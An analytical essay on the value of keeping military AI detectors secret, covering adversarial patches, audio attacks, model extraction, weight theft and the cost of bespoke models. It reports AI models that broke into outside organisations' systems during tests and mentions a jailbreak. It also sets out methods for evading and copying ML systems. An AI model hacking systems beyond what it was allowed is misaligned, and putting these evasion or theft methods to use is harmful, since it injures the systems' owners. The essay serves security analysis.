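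On audio, simple methods did better than a computed attack. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested software that identifies Mandarin speakers by voice and was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A computed attack lowered this to 70%, added static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate, which discards some of the recording, to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate significantly reduced accuracy, and listeners couldn't hear the difference. But the computed attack was at a disadvantage because its designers had built it for transcription software, which it could mislead every time.

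The first premise therefore holds for some tasks and is doubtful for others. None of these tests measured how often a net hides a launcher from a satellite.

### What secrecy and retraining do to simple methods

The second premise is only partly true, because an army with a copy of the detector can use it to choose among simple methods. Suppose the army owns five kinds of net, whose chances of hiding a launcher range from 30% to 70% and average 50%. If the agency uses a commercial detector, the army can test all five nets and pick the best. If the detector is secret and the army has no good surrogate, it has to pick blindly, and its chance of hiding the launcher falls from 70% to 50%.

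Computed patterns can also look like ordinary camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes splinter-shaped patterns in fixed woodland, urban or desert colours. Software moves only the points that determine where the patches lie. The patterns made several versions of a popular detector less likely to find people. An army that prints camouflage cloth anyway could adopt such a pattern at little extra cost, and the cloth would still work as ordinary camouflage if the pattern didn't fool the adversary's model.

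The third premise is weaker, since an agency can often train its model to handle a simple trick. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add imitation branches and nets to their training photographs. Their detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on uncovered ones. Even adding black bars across the photographs raised it to 62.6. The detector recovered less than half of the score it had lost to camouflage, but its training included no photographs of real camouflage.

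Retraining worked even better against the metal reflectors in Zhang and colleagues' radar simulation, restoring nearly all the precision the detector had lost. Each reflector was only a foot wide and sat at the centre of a vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect even without retraining. The reflectors on vehicles also made bright spots that conventional software can find, which might prompt a follow-up check with a camera. Larger reflectors might hide a vehicle completely, but the researchers didn't test them.

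An agency can do this kind of training on an adapted commercial model as well as on a custom one. The protection comes from a better detector, and most of that protection would remain if the adversary found out how the agency had built the detector.

### Computed patches in the open air

The gap that limits the value of secrecy also depends on how well computed attacks work when the adversary knows the model. They work extremely well on image files. Zhang and colleagues designed patches with full knowledge of three vehicle detectors, and detection fell to nearly zero when they added the patches digitally.

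They then printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At about 100 feet the patches could cause detection errors, such as marking the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height they had no effect, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would need to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which is too big for a mobile launcher.

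They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would let the detector identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that mistakes in successive frames are independent, which is unlikely when every frame shows the same patch. The trial had other weaknesses. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, two weren't designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

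Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, explain the problem with distance. Their patch has 256 cells across a panel 2 metres wide. If each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the number of cells across one pixel is

256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.

The camera averages those cells together, so only broad shapes remain visible. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, the whole panel would be less than seven pixels wide.

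In simulation, their patterns raised the attack's success rate against four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over a control patch of the same size. Most of the effect came from having any patch on the vehicle. Printed versions had no detectable effect, but the trial could not rule out a success rate as high as 13%, slightly above the 12% found in simulation.

Other researchers report better results. Shrestha and colleagues cite a trial in which patches on and around real cars fooled an overhead detector, but also note that Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical results. *VFACamou* (2026) presents camouflage for people that made eight detectors less likely to find them, and reports that it works physically against drones. Computed patterns may therefore be a real threat to a low-flying drone's detector but nearly useless against a satellite's.

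For overhead images, distance may protect a model better than secrecy does. In RAND's test on small digital pictures, hiding everything about the model weakened the attack by only 10 points. In its drone trial, attackers who knew everything about the model still failed above about 100 feet. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference is large.

### Tyres, stripes and dummies

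In 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the target with a stored image and abort if the two don't match, though it said they might serve another purpose.

A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave an example of how to confuse computer vision: with tyres on a plane's wings, many models have difficulty recognising it from above, according to the transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as official confirmation of why Russia put tyres on its aircraft. But Moore didn't name Russia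 in that passage or say how often the tyres worked, so her remark is not evidence that they saved any bombers.

Tyres placed on Russian aircraft did not keep Ukrainian drones away in June 2025. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the drones damaged or destroyed aircraft at four Russian air bases. A news report carried by This Is Tucson describes video of drones flying over and under Russian planes, some of them covered with tyres. Human operators flew the drones with help from AI, and a person can presumably still recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

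More recent examples are varied. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, June 2026) describes Russian vehicles painted with bold stripes to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told Chapple that the stripes make a vehicle unlike anything in the model's training images, but that any one paint scheme would soon stop working. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian troops were leaving dummy launchers in plain view near better-hidden real equipment. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in trenches. Deception can also work without a physical decoy, as in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), where Maurin recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, knowing that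 Russian forces were listening.

These reports show that armies use simple deception against machines, but not how often it works. Retraining may not be enough to counter it. Moore warned that if an agency takes six months to teach its model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The army can change the cover with little effort, while the agency needs new examples each time.

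### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, which makes both computed and simple deception harder. Neither a patch nor a net hides a radio transmission, for example. They also suggest running detectors on the same image at several sizes, since a patch that works at one size probably won't work at all of them.

The benefit depends on how the agency combines the results. Suppose a launcher under a net has a 20% chance of detection by camera, 90% by radar and 30% by its radio signals. An inflatable decoy has a 90% chance of fooling the camera, 20% of fooling the radar and 10% of fooling the radio intercept, because someone may transmit false messages nearby. If the three sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

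| Rule for raising an alert | Chance of finding the hidden launcher | Chance of reporting the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects a launcher | 20% | 90% |
| At least two sensors detect one | 40% | 25% |
| Any sensor detects one | 94% | 93% |

A majority vote among sensors is good at rejecting decoys but misses most hidden launchers. Accepting a detection from any one sensor finds more of the launchers but also lets in more decoys. The agency can do better by keeping each sensor's result and sending disagreements to an analyst, who may look again if there is a strong radar echo under what looks like forest.

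Zhang and colleagues warn against simple voting for a similar reason. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. The software also discarded its record of her movements whenever it changed her classification, which it did at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. The researchers recommend keeping a continuous record of each object and adding every new detection to it, even when the sensors disagree about what the object is.

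Decoys also have to be more convincing when there are more sensors. The War Zone quotes General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, as saying that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough and that a decoy must imitate the real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity. Such a decoy costs more than an inflatable one, whatever model the agency uses.

### Text, sound and pictures that arrive as files

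Physical limits don't protect a model that analyzes documents or pictures from the internet. An adversary would have to break into the agency's network to alter a satellite image pixel by pixel, and with that access it could do more serious damage. But an adversary that posts a false photograph or plants a forged memo creates the file directly. Websites may compress a picture, but paint, weather and distance don't degrade the attack.

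In RAND's tests on speech, Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that transcription software wrote "continue forward", while a person heard no change. When they played such recordings into a microphone and sent them by radio, the noise this added ruined the attack. Leaking the audio file would have avoided that noise. Newer attacks may survive being played aloud. Zhang and colleagues cite one that worked 70% to 100% of the time this way, although researchers usually test such attacks in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

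Simple tricks work on files too. Alecci and colleagues cite research in which typing errors misled software that looks for abusive comments, and invisible characters disrupted several commercial language services. An agency can remove invisible characters before its model reads the text, but attacks it doesn't anticipate are harder to filter out. Computed attacks keep much more of their strength on files than on vehicles, so their advantage over simple tricks, which limits how much secrecy can help, is probably larger for files. An agency may therefore gain more by hiding the model that summarises documents than the one that searches satellite images for launchers.

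## How secrets about a model get out

Hiding a model helps only until the secret gets out, and Kerckhoffs expected secret designs to leak eventually. But an agency must keep several secrets about a single model, and some leak more easily, help an adversary more, or take longer to replace than others.

### What each secret is worth

The table puts first the secrets whose loss would most help an army to hide its launcher. The replacement times are rough estimates.

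| Secret | What the army gains | Likely routes | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The detector itself, to test disguises on without limit | Intrusion, a bribed insider, captured equipment | Days or weeks, for a new training run |
| Training data | Close surrogates for this detector and its successors | Intrusion, labelling contractors | Years, if at all |
| Backbone | A disguise that probably works if the agency adapted the backbone lightly | Engineers' conversations, publications, the supplier | Weeks or months |
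| Class list | A better-aimed disguise | Labelling contractors, manuals, alerts shared with allies | Months of relabelling |
| Supplier | A short list of likely backbones | Contract notices, press releases | Months or years, for a new contract |
| That the agency uses a model | A reason to disguise vehicles from software as well as people | Budgets, speeches | Never |

The weights are the most important secret to protect, but only slightly more important than the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an attacker with only the training data and architecture did almost as much damage as one with the weights. Stolen data also stays useful for longer than stolen weights. The agency can train new weights within weeks, but it will use largely the same photographs, so a thief who has them can build a new surrogate each time. If the army can already collect good substitute pictures, though,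 stealing the archive may add little to its chances of fooling the model.

The supplier's name is one of the less useful secrets to an adversary unless the agency uses a shared model. In that case, the adversary's army can buy the same product, and knowing the name is almost as useful as having the weights. An agency can hardly hide that it uses models, since NGA's officials describe their plans in public.

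A model's design tends to leak before its weights do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some kinds of know-how. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole design and each of the others knows only a part. The drawback for an agency is that engineers who can't see the whole system will find it harder to improve.

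### Copying a model from its answers

An adversary doesn't need to steal a model if it can put questions to it. It sends the target *f* many inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ, records the answers, and trains its own model *g* to give the same ones:

minimise Σ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)).

Here L measures how far apart the two answers are. This is ordinary training, except that the target supplies the labels. The copy learns more from numerical scores than from labels alone. A score of 0.51 for "launcher" shows that a picture lies close to the boundary between launchers and everything else, whereas the label shows only which side it is on.

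According to Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, an outsider can make an approximate or high-fidelity copy of a model from its answers, but a perfect copy requires the model file. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether answers could reveal the exact weights, with some thinking it very easy and others obviously infeasible. An army doesn't need the exact weights, because an approximate copy is already a good surrogate for the model.

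If the detector's outputs stay inside a classified network, the army can still supply inputs by parking vehicles where a satellite will photograph them, but it never receives the outputs f(xᵢ) it needs to train *g*. It may occasionally guess one from an air strike. Rashid and Such's attacker trained its surrogates on up to about 1,500 outputs. At one output a week, the army would need almost 29 years to collect that many, and the agency would have changed its detector long before then.

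Some outputs may leave the network anyway. An ally may receive the alerts, or a ministry may publish a satellite picture with the detector's boxes still drawn on it. The vendor may also sell the same detector to other customers. An organisation can reveal its model's outputs without noticing, as users of one email filter did.

### Three detectors that outsiders copied or took apart

Proofpoint, a security company, sells a filter that scores incoming email for spam. The filter wrote its scores into each message's header, which contains technical details that few people read. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the filter and use it to write emails that the real one would score favourably. This attack is known as Proof Pudding. One way to get the scores was to email addresses that didn't exist, because some customers' mail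 systems returned these messages with the header attached.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the problem as low severity. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Such frequent updates make a copy outdated, but they depend on a steady supply of new spam, and an agency has no comparable supply of new launchers.

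How long Proofpoint's secret lasted is unclear, because anyone who received a header could read the scores from the start. The NIST record links to slides from a September 2019 conference, probably those for DerbyCon's *42* (2019), a talk on how attackers can use machine learning. NIST published its record more than six months later. Customers could stop the leak by removing the header, which Proofpoint says did not make the filter less effective.

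Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to separate harmful programs from harmless ones. Researchers at Skylight Cyber studied the software and found that its model was strongly biased towards files associated with a particular video game. When they added strings of text from the game to the end of known malware, the model classified most of it as harmless. Skylight reports in its summary in the AI Incident Database that this worked on all ten leading malicious programs of May 2019.

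CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time by Skylight's count and 50% by Cylance's. At either rate, losing the secret let unskilled attackers disguise malware without rewriting it. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight went public on 18 July 2019 without first giving Cylance time to prepare a patch. Cylance issued one three days later, on 21 July. These dates don't show how long the secret had lasted or whether anyone else had found the weakness earlier. The CERT Coordination Center thought the patched model would almost certainly still give attackers enough room to tamper with files.

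Apple's NeuralHash is a neural network that turns a photograph into a 96-bit fingerprint. In early August 2021 Apple announced that it would use these fingerprints to find known images of child abuse among photographs being uploaded to its servers. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that a programmer published a working reconstruction on 18 August, and that within hours somebody claimed to have made two different images with the same fingerprint. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports that the programmer had found the network in iOS 14.3, which Apple had released the previous December. The network had been on customers' phones for about eight months, but it stayed secret for only about two weeks after the announcement gave people a reason to look for it. Apple said that the published version was not the final one.

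Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and tested what attacks this made possible. They tried to alter each of 10,000 ordinary photographs so that its fingerprint matched that of a picture in a separate collection of dog pictures. They succeeded with 91% of the photographs, and many of the changes were hard to see. An attacker could use such matches to flood the system with false alarms. They also found that small changes to a picture could stop it from matching its original fingerprint, which would let an abuser hide the picture from the system.

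Apple had planned for people to inspect the network. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes further checks. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple's servers could decrypt any of them. The servers would then test those pictures with a second, independent fingerprinting network, and a person would review any that still matched. An attacker who had taken NeuralHash from a phone would still lack the second network.

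Cylance and Apple put their models on machines that customers owned, and Proofpoint's customers sent out its model's scores with their email. Because none of these models was confined to a closed network, the cases can't show how long a detector would stay secret on an agency's own servers. They are more relevant to a detector on a drone that an enemy can shoot down.

### Stealing the weights

To learn about a model on a closed network, an adversary has to break in, recruit an insider or tamper with the equipment. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They also described the protection needed against five kinds of attacker.

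| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

In 2024 the researchers judged level 5 impossible to achieve. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

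RAND had the largest commercial models in mind. Unlike those models, an agency's detector needn't serve customers over the internet, so the agency can isolate it from the start, which is one of the measures at level 5. But isolation is imperfect. One expert told RAND that tests on secret and top-secret networks found about 300 unintended communications with the internet each year. State hackers have also used USB sticks to get malicious software into isolated networks, sometimes for years before anyone noticed.

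The detector may also be much smaller, which makes it easier to steal. RAND's researchers assume that a leading model takes up terabytes, which gives defenders time to notice someone copying it. NeuralHash has 1.8 million weights, or 7.2 megabytes at four bytes each. If a security device limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, while copying out a detector the size of NeuralHash takes about seven seconds. Compression could make large models faster to steal too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking language models more than 16-fold with little loss of quality, which would cut the 11 days to about 17 hours.

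A thief with access to the hardware may be able to steal a model without using the network. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite an attack that reads an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor. They add that breaking into an AI system is often more practical than calculating adversarial examples, if the attacker can reach the system. An intruder could also alter the detector so that it ignores launchers. Copying the weights may be harder to notice, because it leaves the detector unchanged.

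### How matters stand in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful spy has good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights from such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

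AI models can now carry out intrusions themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic confirmed that three of its Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the company had given the models internet access by mistake and that each took a different approach to hacking external systems. These were real systems whose owners had not agreed to a test, so the episode is better evidence than a staged exercise, but it doesn't show that a model could get into an isolated network.

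Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency. An unnamed US official gave a more cautious account of the tests in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). This official said that Mythos had identified weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

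Even the cautious version should worry an agency with a secret detector, since finding a weakness is usually much of the work of breaking in. Other states may soon have similar tools, if they don't already. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses first, as the US agencies were doing, but nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders gain more on a classified network.

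### A theft on the first day

An adversary could copy a detector's weights on the day the agency deploys it, without the agency ever finding out. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one method, a hidden circuit that leaks a model's weights through a wireless device's own transmissions without alerting its owner. The circuit could be in place before the device is delivered. This method would suit a drone or a field radio better than a server with no transmitter.

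Suppose also that the detector misses 20% of disguised launchers when the army has to guess at its weights, and 70% when the army has a copy. An agency that knows its weights are public will not trust the detector alone, so it pays for a radar check that finds 90% of the launchers the detector misses. Only 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% then stay hidden. An agency that believes its weights are secret skips the radar check to save money.

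| Situation | Radar check | Launchers that stay hidden | Share the agency expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are secret | No | 20% | 20% |
| The weights are public | Yes | 7% | 7% |
| The adversary has secretly copied the weights | No | 70% | 20% |

The agency with the undetected theft misses ten times as many launchers as the one that kept no secret. It also draws the wrong conclusion when the detector finds nothing. Suppose analysts think a forest is as likely as not to contain a disguised launcher, and the detector never raises false alarms. If it stays silent and they believe it misses 20% of launchers, they will put the chance that one is there at

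(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

With the true figure of 70%, the chance is 41%. An agency that knew this might send another satellite.

Most of the harm comes from the agency's decision not to pay for the radar because it trusted the secret. If it had paid for the radar, the theft would have raised the share of hidden launchers from 2% to 7%. The army can also make the theft harder to discover by saving its best disguise for the few occasions that matter most.

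### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy can still be worth having even if it eventually ends, because an adversary who steals the model later can't hide launchers the agency has already found. A theft may also use up the adversary's scarce resources. According to RAND, even the most advanced states seldom mount their largest cyber operations. But they can reuse many of the tools, so another theft may use up much less than the first.

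The time that secrecy buys depends on how often thefts happen and how often the agency replaces its model. If thefts occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and the agency replaces the model every R years, the deployed version is secret for an average share of the time equal to

(1 − e^(−λR)) / (λR).

| The agency replaces its model every | Secret share, with a theft every 2 years on average | Secret share, with a theft every 6 months on average |
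|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88% | 63% |
| Year | 79% | 43% |
| 3 years | 52% | 17% |
| 5 years | 37% | 10% |

These shares are upper limits, reached only if each replacement shuts the thief out and makes the old copy useless. But a retrained detector of the same design may closely resemble its predecessor, and an intruder who is still inside the network can copy the new weights on the first day they are used.

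Nobody outside the agencies knows λ, but an agency could estimate it by testing. At level 4, RAND's researchers recommend that an organization repeatedly try to smuggle out its own weights. The agency could record how many days its testers need, with and without the help of AI models, and how many more days pass before the defenders notice. It could also plant false weight files that no employee has reason to open, so that any access to them would show roughly when an intrusion took place. Another team could measure how long it takes to identify the backbone and class list using only contracts, publications and interviews with former staff.

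Records of past thefts are a less reliable guide because they include only the thefts that somebody discovered. An agency that relies on them will probably think its secrets last longer than they do.

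## What a bespoke government model costs and when it is worth it

An agency that trains a model from scratch gives an adversary no public backbone to practise on, and no supplier can switch the model off. But the agency must pay for all the training and find the model's faults by itself, and the model may be less accurate. The size of these drawbacks depends on the job. A detector that finds vehicles in radar images can be small because its task is narrow. A model for reading intercepted documents and answering analysts' questions must cover languages, chemistry, politics and much more. Only a general model like this needs training on the scale of the leading AI companies.

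| | Shared model | Adapted model | Bespoke model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | The vendor pays | The agency pays for labels and some computing | The agency pays for everything |
| Upkeep | Part of the price | Retraining whenever the public model changes | A permanent team |
| Capability | The best on sale | Close to the model it started from | Often equal for a narrow sensor, months or years behind for language |
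| Outside testing | Every other user and researcher | Covers only the public part | Only what the agency arranges |
| Replacement | A quick contract, then months of moving work over | The same, plus retraining | Weeks for a small detector, many months for a language model |
| Control of supply | The vendor or its government can end access | Safe from the vendor if the agency holds the weights | Safe from the vendor |

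### Narrow sensor models

Computing for a narrow model is cheap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an advanced AI chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Training a detector for two weeks on eight such chips takes 8 × 24 × 14 = 2,688 chip-hours, which cost about $4,000 to $8,000. Developers also train many versions that they discard. At the three AI companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on computing for research and development. If the same shares applied to the detector, its total computing bill would be under $90,000.

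Engineers and labels make up most of the cost of a bespoke detector. An adapted detector needs the same labels and most of the same engineers, so the difference in price is small.

The bespoke detector may also be just as accurate. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2025) compared large pretrained models for satellite images, genetics and time series with ordinary networks trained only on the task's own data. With careful tuning, the ordinary networks matched or beat the pretrained ones. But this depends on having enough labelled examples, as the face-recognition test described earlier showed. An agency with only a few dozen pictures of a new launcher could first train a private backbone on its archive of other radar images.

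### General language models

A leading language model costs thousands of times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train in 2025. At about $2 per chip-hour, that is $490 million. The estimate is rough because it relies on vague public statements by xAI, and it covers only that model's training. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs.

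Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, though that presumably includes the cost of serving customers. An intelligence agency can't match this spending on its own budget.

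It is much cheaper to follow the leaders at a distance. Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on a general index of capability that Epoch AI compiles. Kimi came out less than seven months later and used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations in training, about one eighty-sixth of the estimate for Grok 4. Denain and Wu convert calculations into money as follows:

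cost = calculations / (chip speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per hour.

Training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 6.5 million chip-hours if each chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and ran at a quarter of that speed. At $2.25 per chip-hour, that is about $15 million. If this final run was between 10% and 23% of the total computing cost, the total was roughly $65 million to $150 million, excluding salaries and data. This fits the accounts of two other Chinese developers. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million.

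A government could afford that, but followers save money partly by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. An agency that trained a model on Claude's answers would probably save money too. But its model would learn to respond as Claude does, perhaps with some of the same mistakes, and the adversary can buy access to Claude. The cheapest way to build a bespoke language model may therefore reduce the unfamiliarity the agency is paying for.

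### How far behind the agency would be

An agency that instead adapts the best open-weight model gives up a few months of progress. According to Epoch AI, such models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap on its index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for computer security and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

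A bespoke model starts at least that far behind unless the agency's team is better than Moonshot's, and the agency then has to keep up with newer models. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. An agency that takes a year to train, test and approve a model will be comparing it with products released after the project began.

Buying answers from a vendor is cheap by comparison. The Decoder reports that in mid-2026 a programming task cost between $2.49 and $11.80, depending on which of three leading models did it. Even at the higher price, the amount Z.ai spends on research computing in a year would pay for 18 million tasks.

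Specialist training does not always make up the difference. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archive. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* found that GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks for which both had results.

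Adapting a general model to a subject doesn't always help either. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they came from. When the question included a few worked examples, the medical language models did better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%, with no clear difference in the rest. Those models were small by today's standards. Secret reporting also differs from medicine, because general models have already been trained on a lot of medical text. But an agency can give a general model the relevant secret documents along with a question instead of training it on them.

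### The cost of losing outside testers

A public model's users find its faults at no charge to the agency. Suppose a model makes a particular serious mistake once in 100,000 uses. If the public uses it 10 million times a day, the mistake occurs 100 times a day and somebody will probably report it soon. If 500 analysts each use a bespoke model 20 times a day, the mistake occurs once every ten days, and the analyst who sees it may not recognise it or may dismiss it as a fluke.

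The agency can pay its own testers, but they have to test everything the public would have tested. It would also lose the benefit of programmes that test commercial models for the whole government. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in one such programme, which companies join voluntarily.

This loss is much smaller for a radar detector. The public doesn't look for missile launchers in radar images, so even a commercial detector gets little useful testing from outsiders. An agency that adapts a language model also loses some of the benefit of outside testing, because outsiders tested the model before the agency changed it. The agency can repeat the published tests on its own version, which takes less work than inventing them.

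### What governments do in 2026

The United States mostly buys commercial models and runs them in protected settings. Its Defense Department offers the GenAI.mil platform to more than 3 million staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that approved versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini, the platform's first model, in August 2026. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified information. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT Mil keeps the department's data in its own environment and doesn't use it for training.

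In May 2026 the department also announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counts seven companies, while DefenseScoop counts eight. Two of them, Nvidia and Reflection, make open models. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called such models an "American alternative" to China's (*US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, San Mateo Daily Journal). An agency that wants to hold the weights of a strong model but distrusts Chinese developers needs such an alternative.

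Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a more recent proposal to train copies of commercial models on secret data, in a data centre cleared for classified projects. According to The Decoder, the department would own the data and try unclassified material first, and company staff would need security clearance to see any of the data. The Decoder calls this the first time that sensitive intelligence would become part of the models themselves. But NGA's head had already spoken in 2025 of training industry models on his agency's reporting, so the new part may be the level of secrecy or the kind of model.

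One aim of building custom government models is to have them do what their users ask. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the department wanted "minimal refusal rates". Protection from deception isn't the stated reason for building these models. An adversary can still practise on the ordinary ChatGPT, but can't check how much the military version differs from it.

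Other governments are making similar choices:

- France is buying from a domestic company. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so an adversary may be able to download a close relative of what the French forces use.
- In China, researchers with links to the army adapted a version of Meta's public Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence, as Reuters reported in November 2024.
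- Switzerland's public universities trained a national model, Apertus, from the start and published its weights in September 2025.
- South Korea's government chose five teams in 2025 to build national models of their own.

None of these is a bespoke model for a single secret user. The Swiss and Korean programmes make their countries less dependent on foreign companies, but an adversary can obtain Apertus as easily as any other public model.

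Security rules can also set users back by more than a few months of model progress. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a US official saying in September 2026 that 20 minutes with a private subscription to Claude achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, but the official attributed the gap to GenAI.mil being unable to connect to other software, read an inbox or run agents, and a bespoke model on the same platform would have the same problem.

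### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The best recent argument for independence comes from a supply failure rather than from deception by an adversary. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the department, was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

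On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to limit access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, reports that the order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way round a model's restrictions. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including allied governments.

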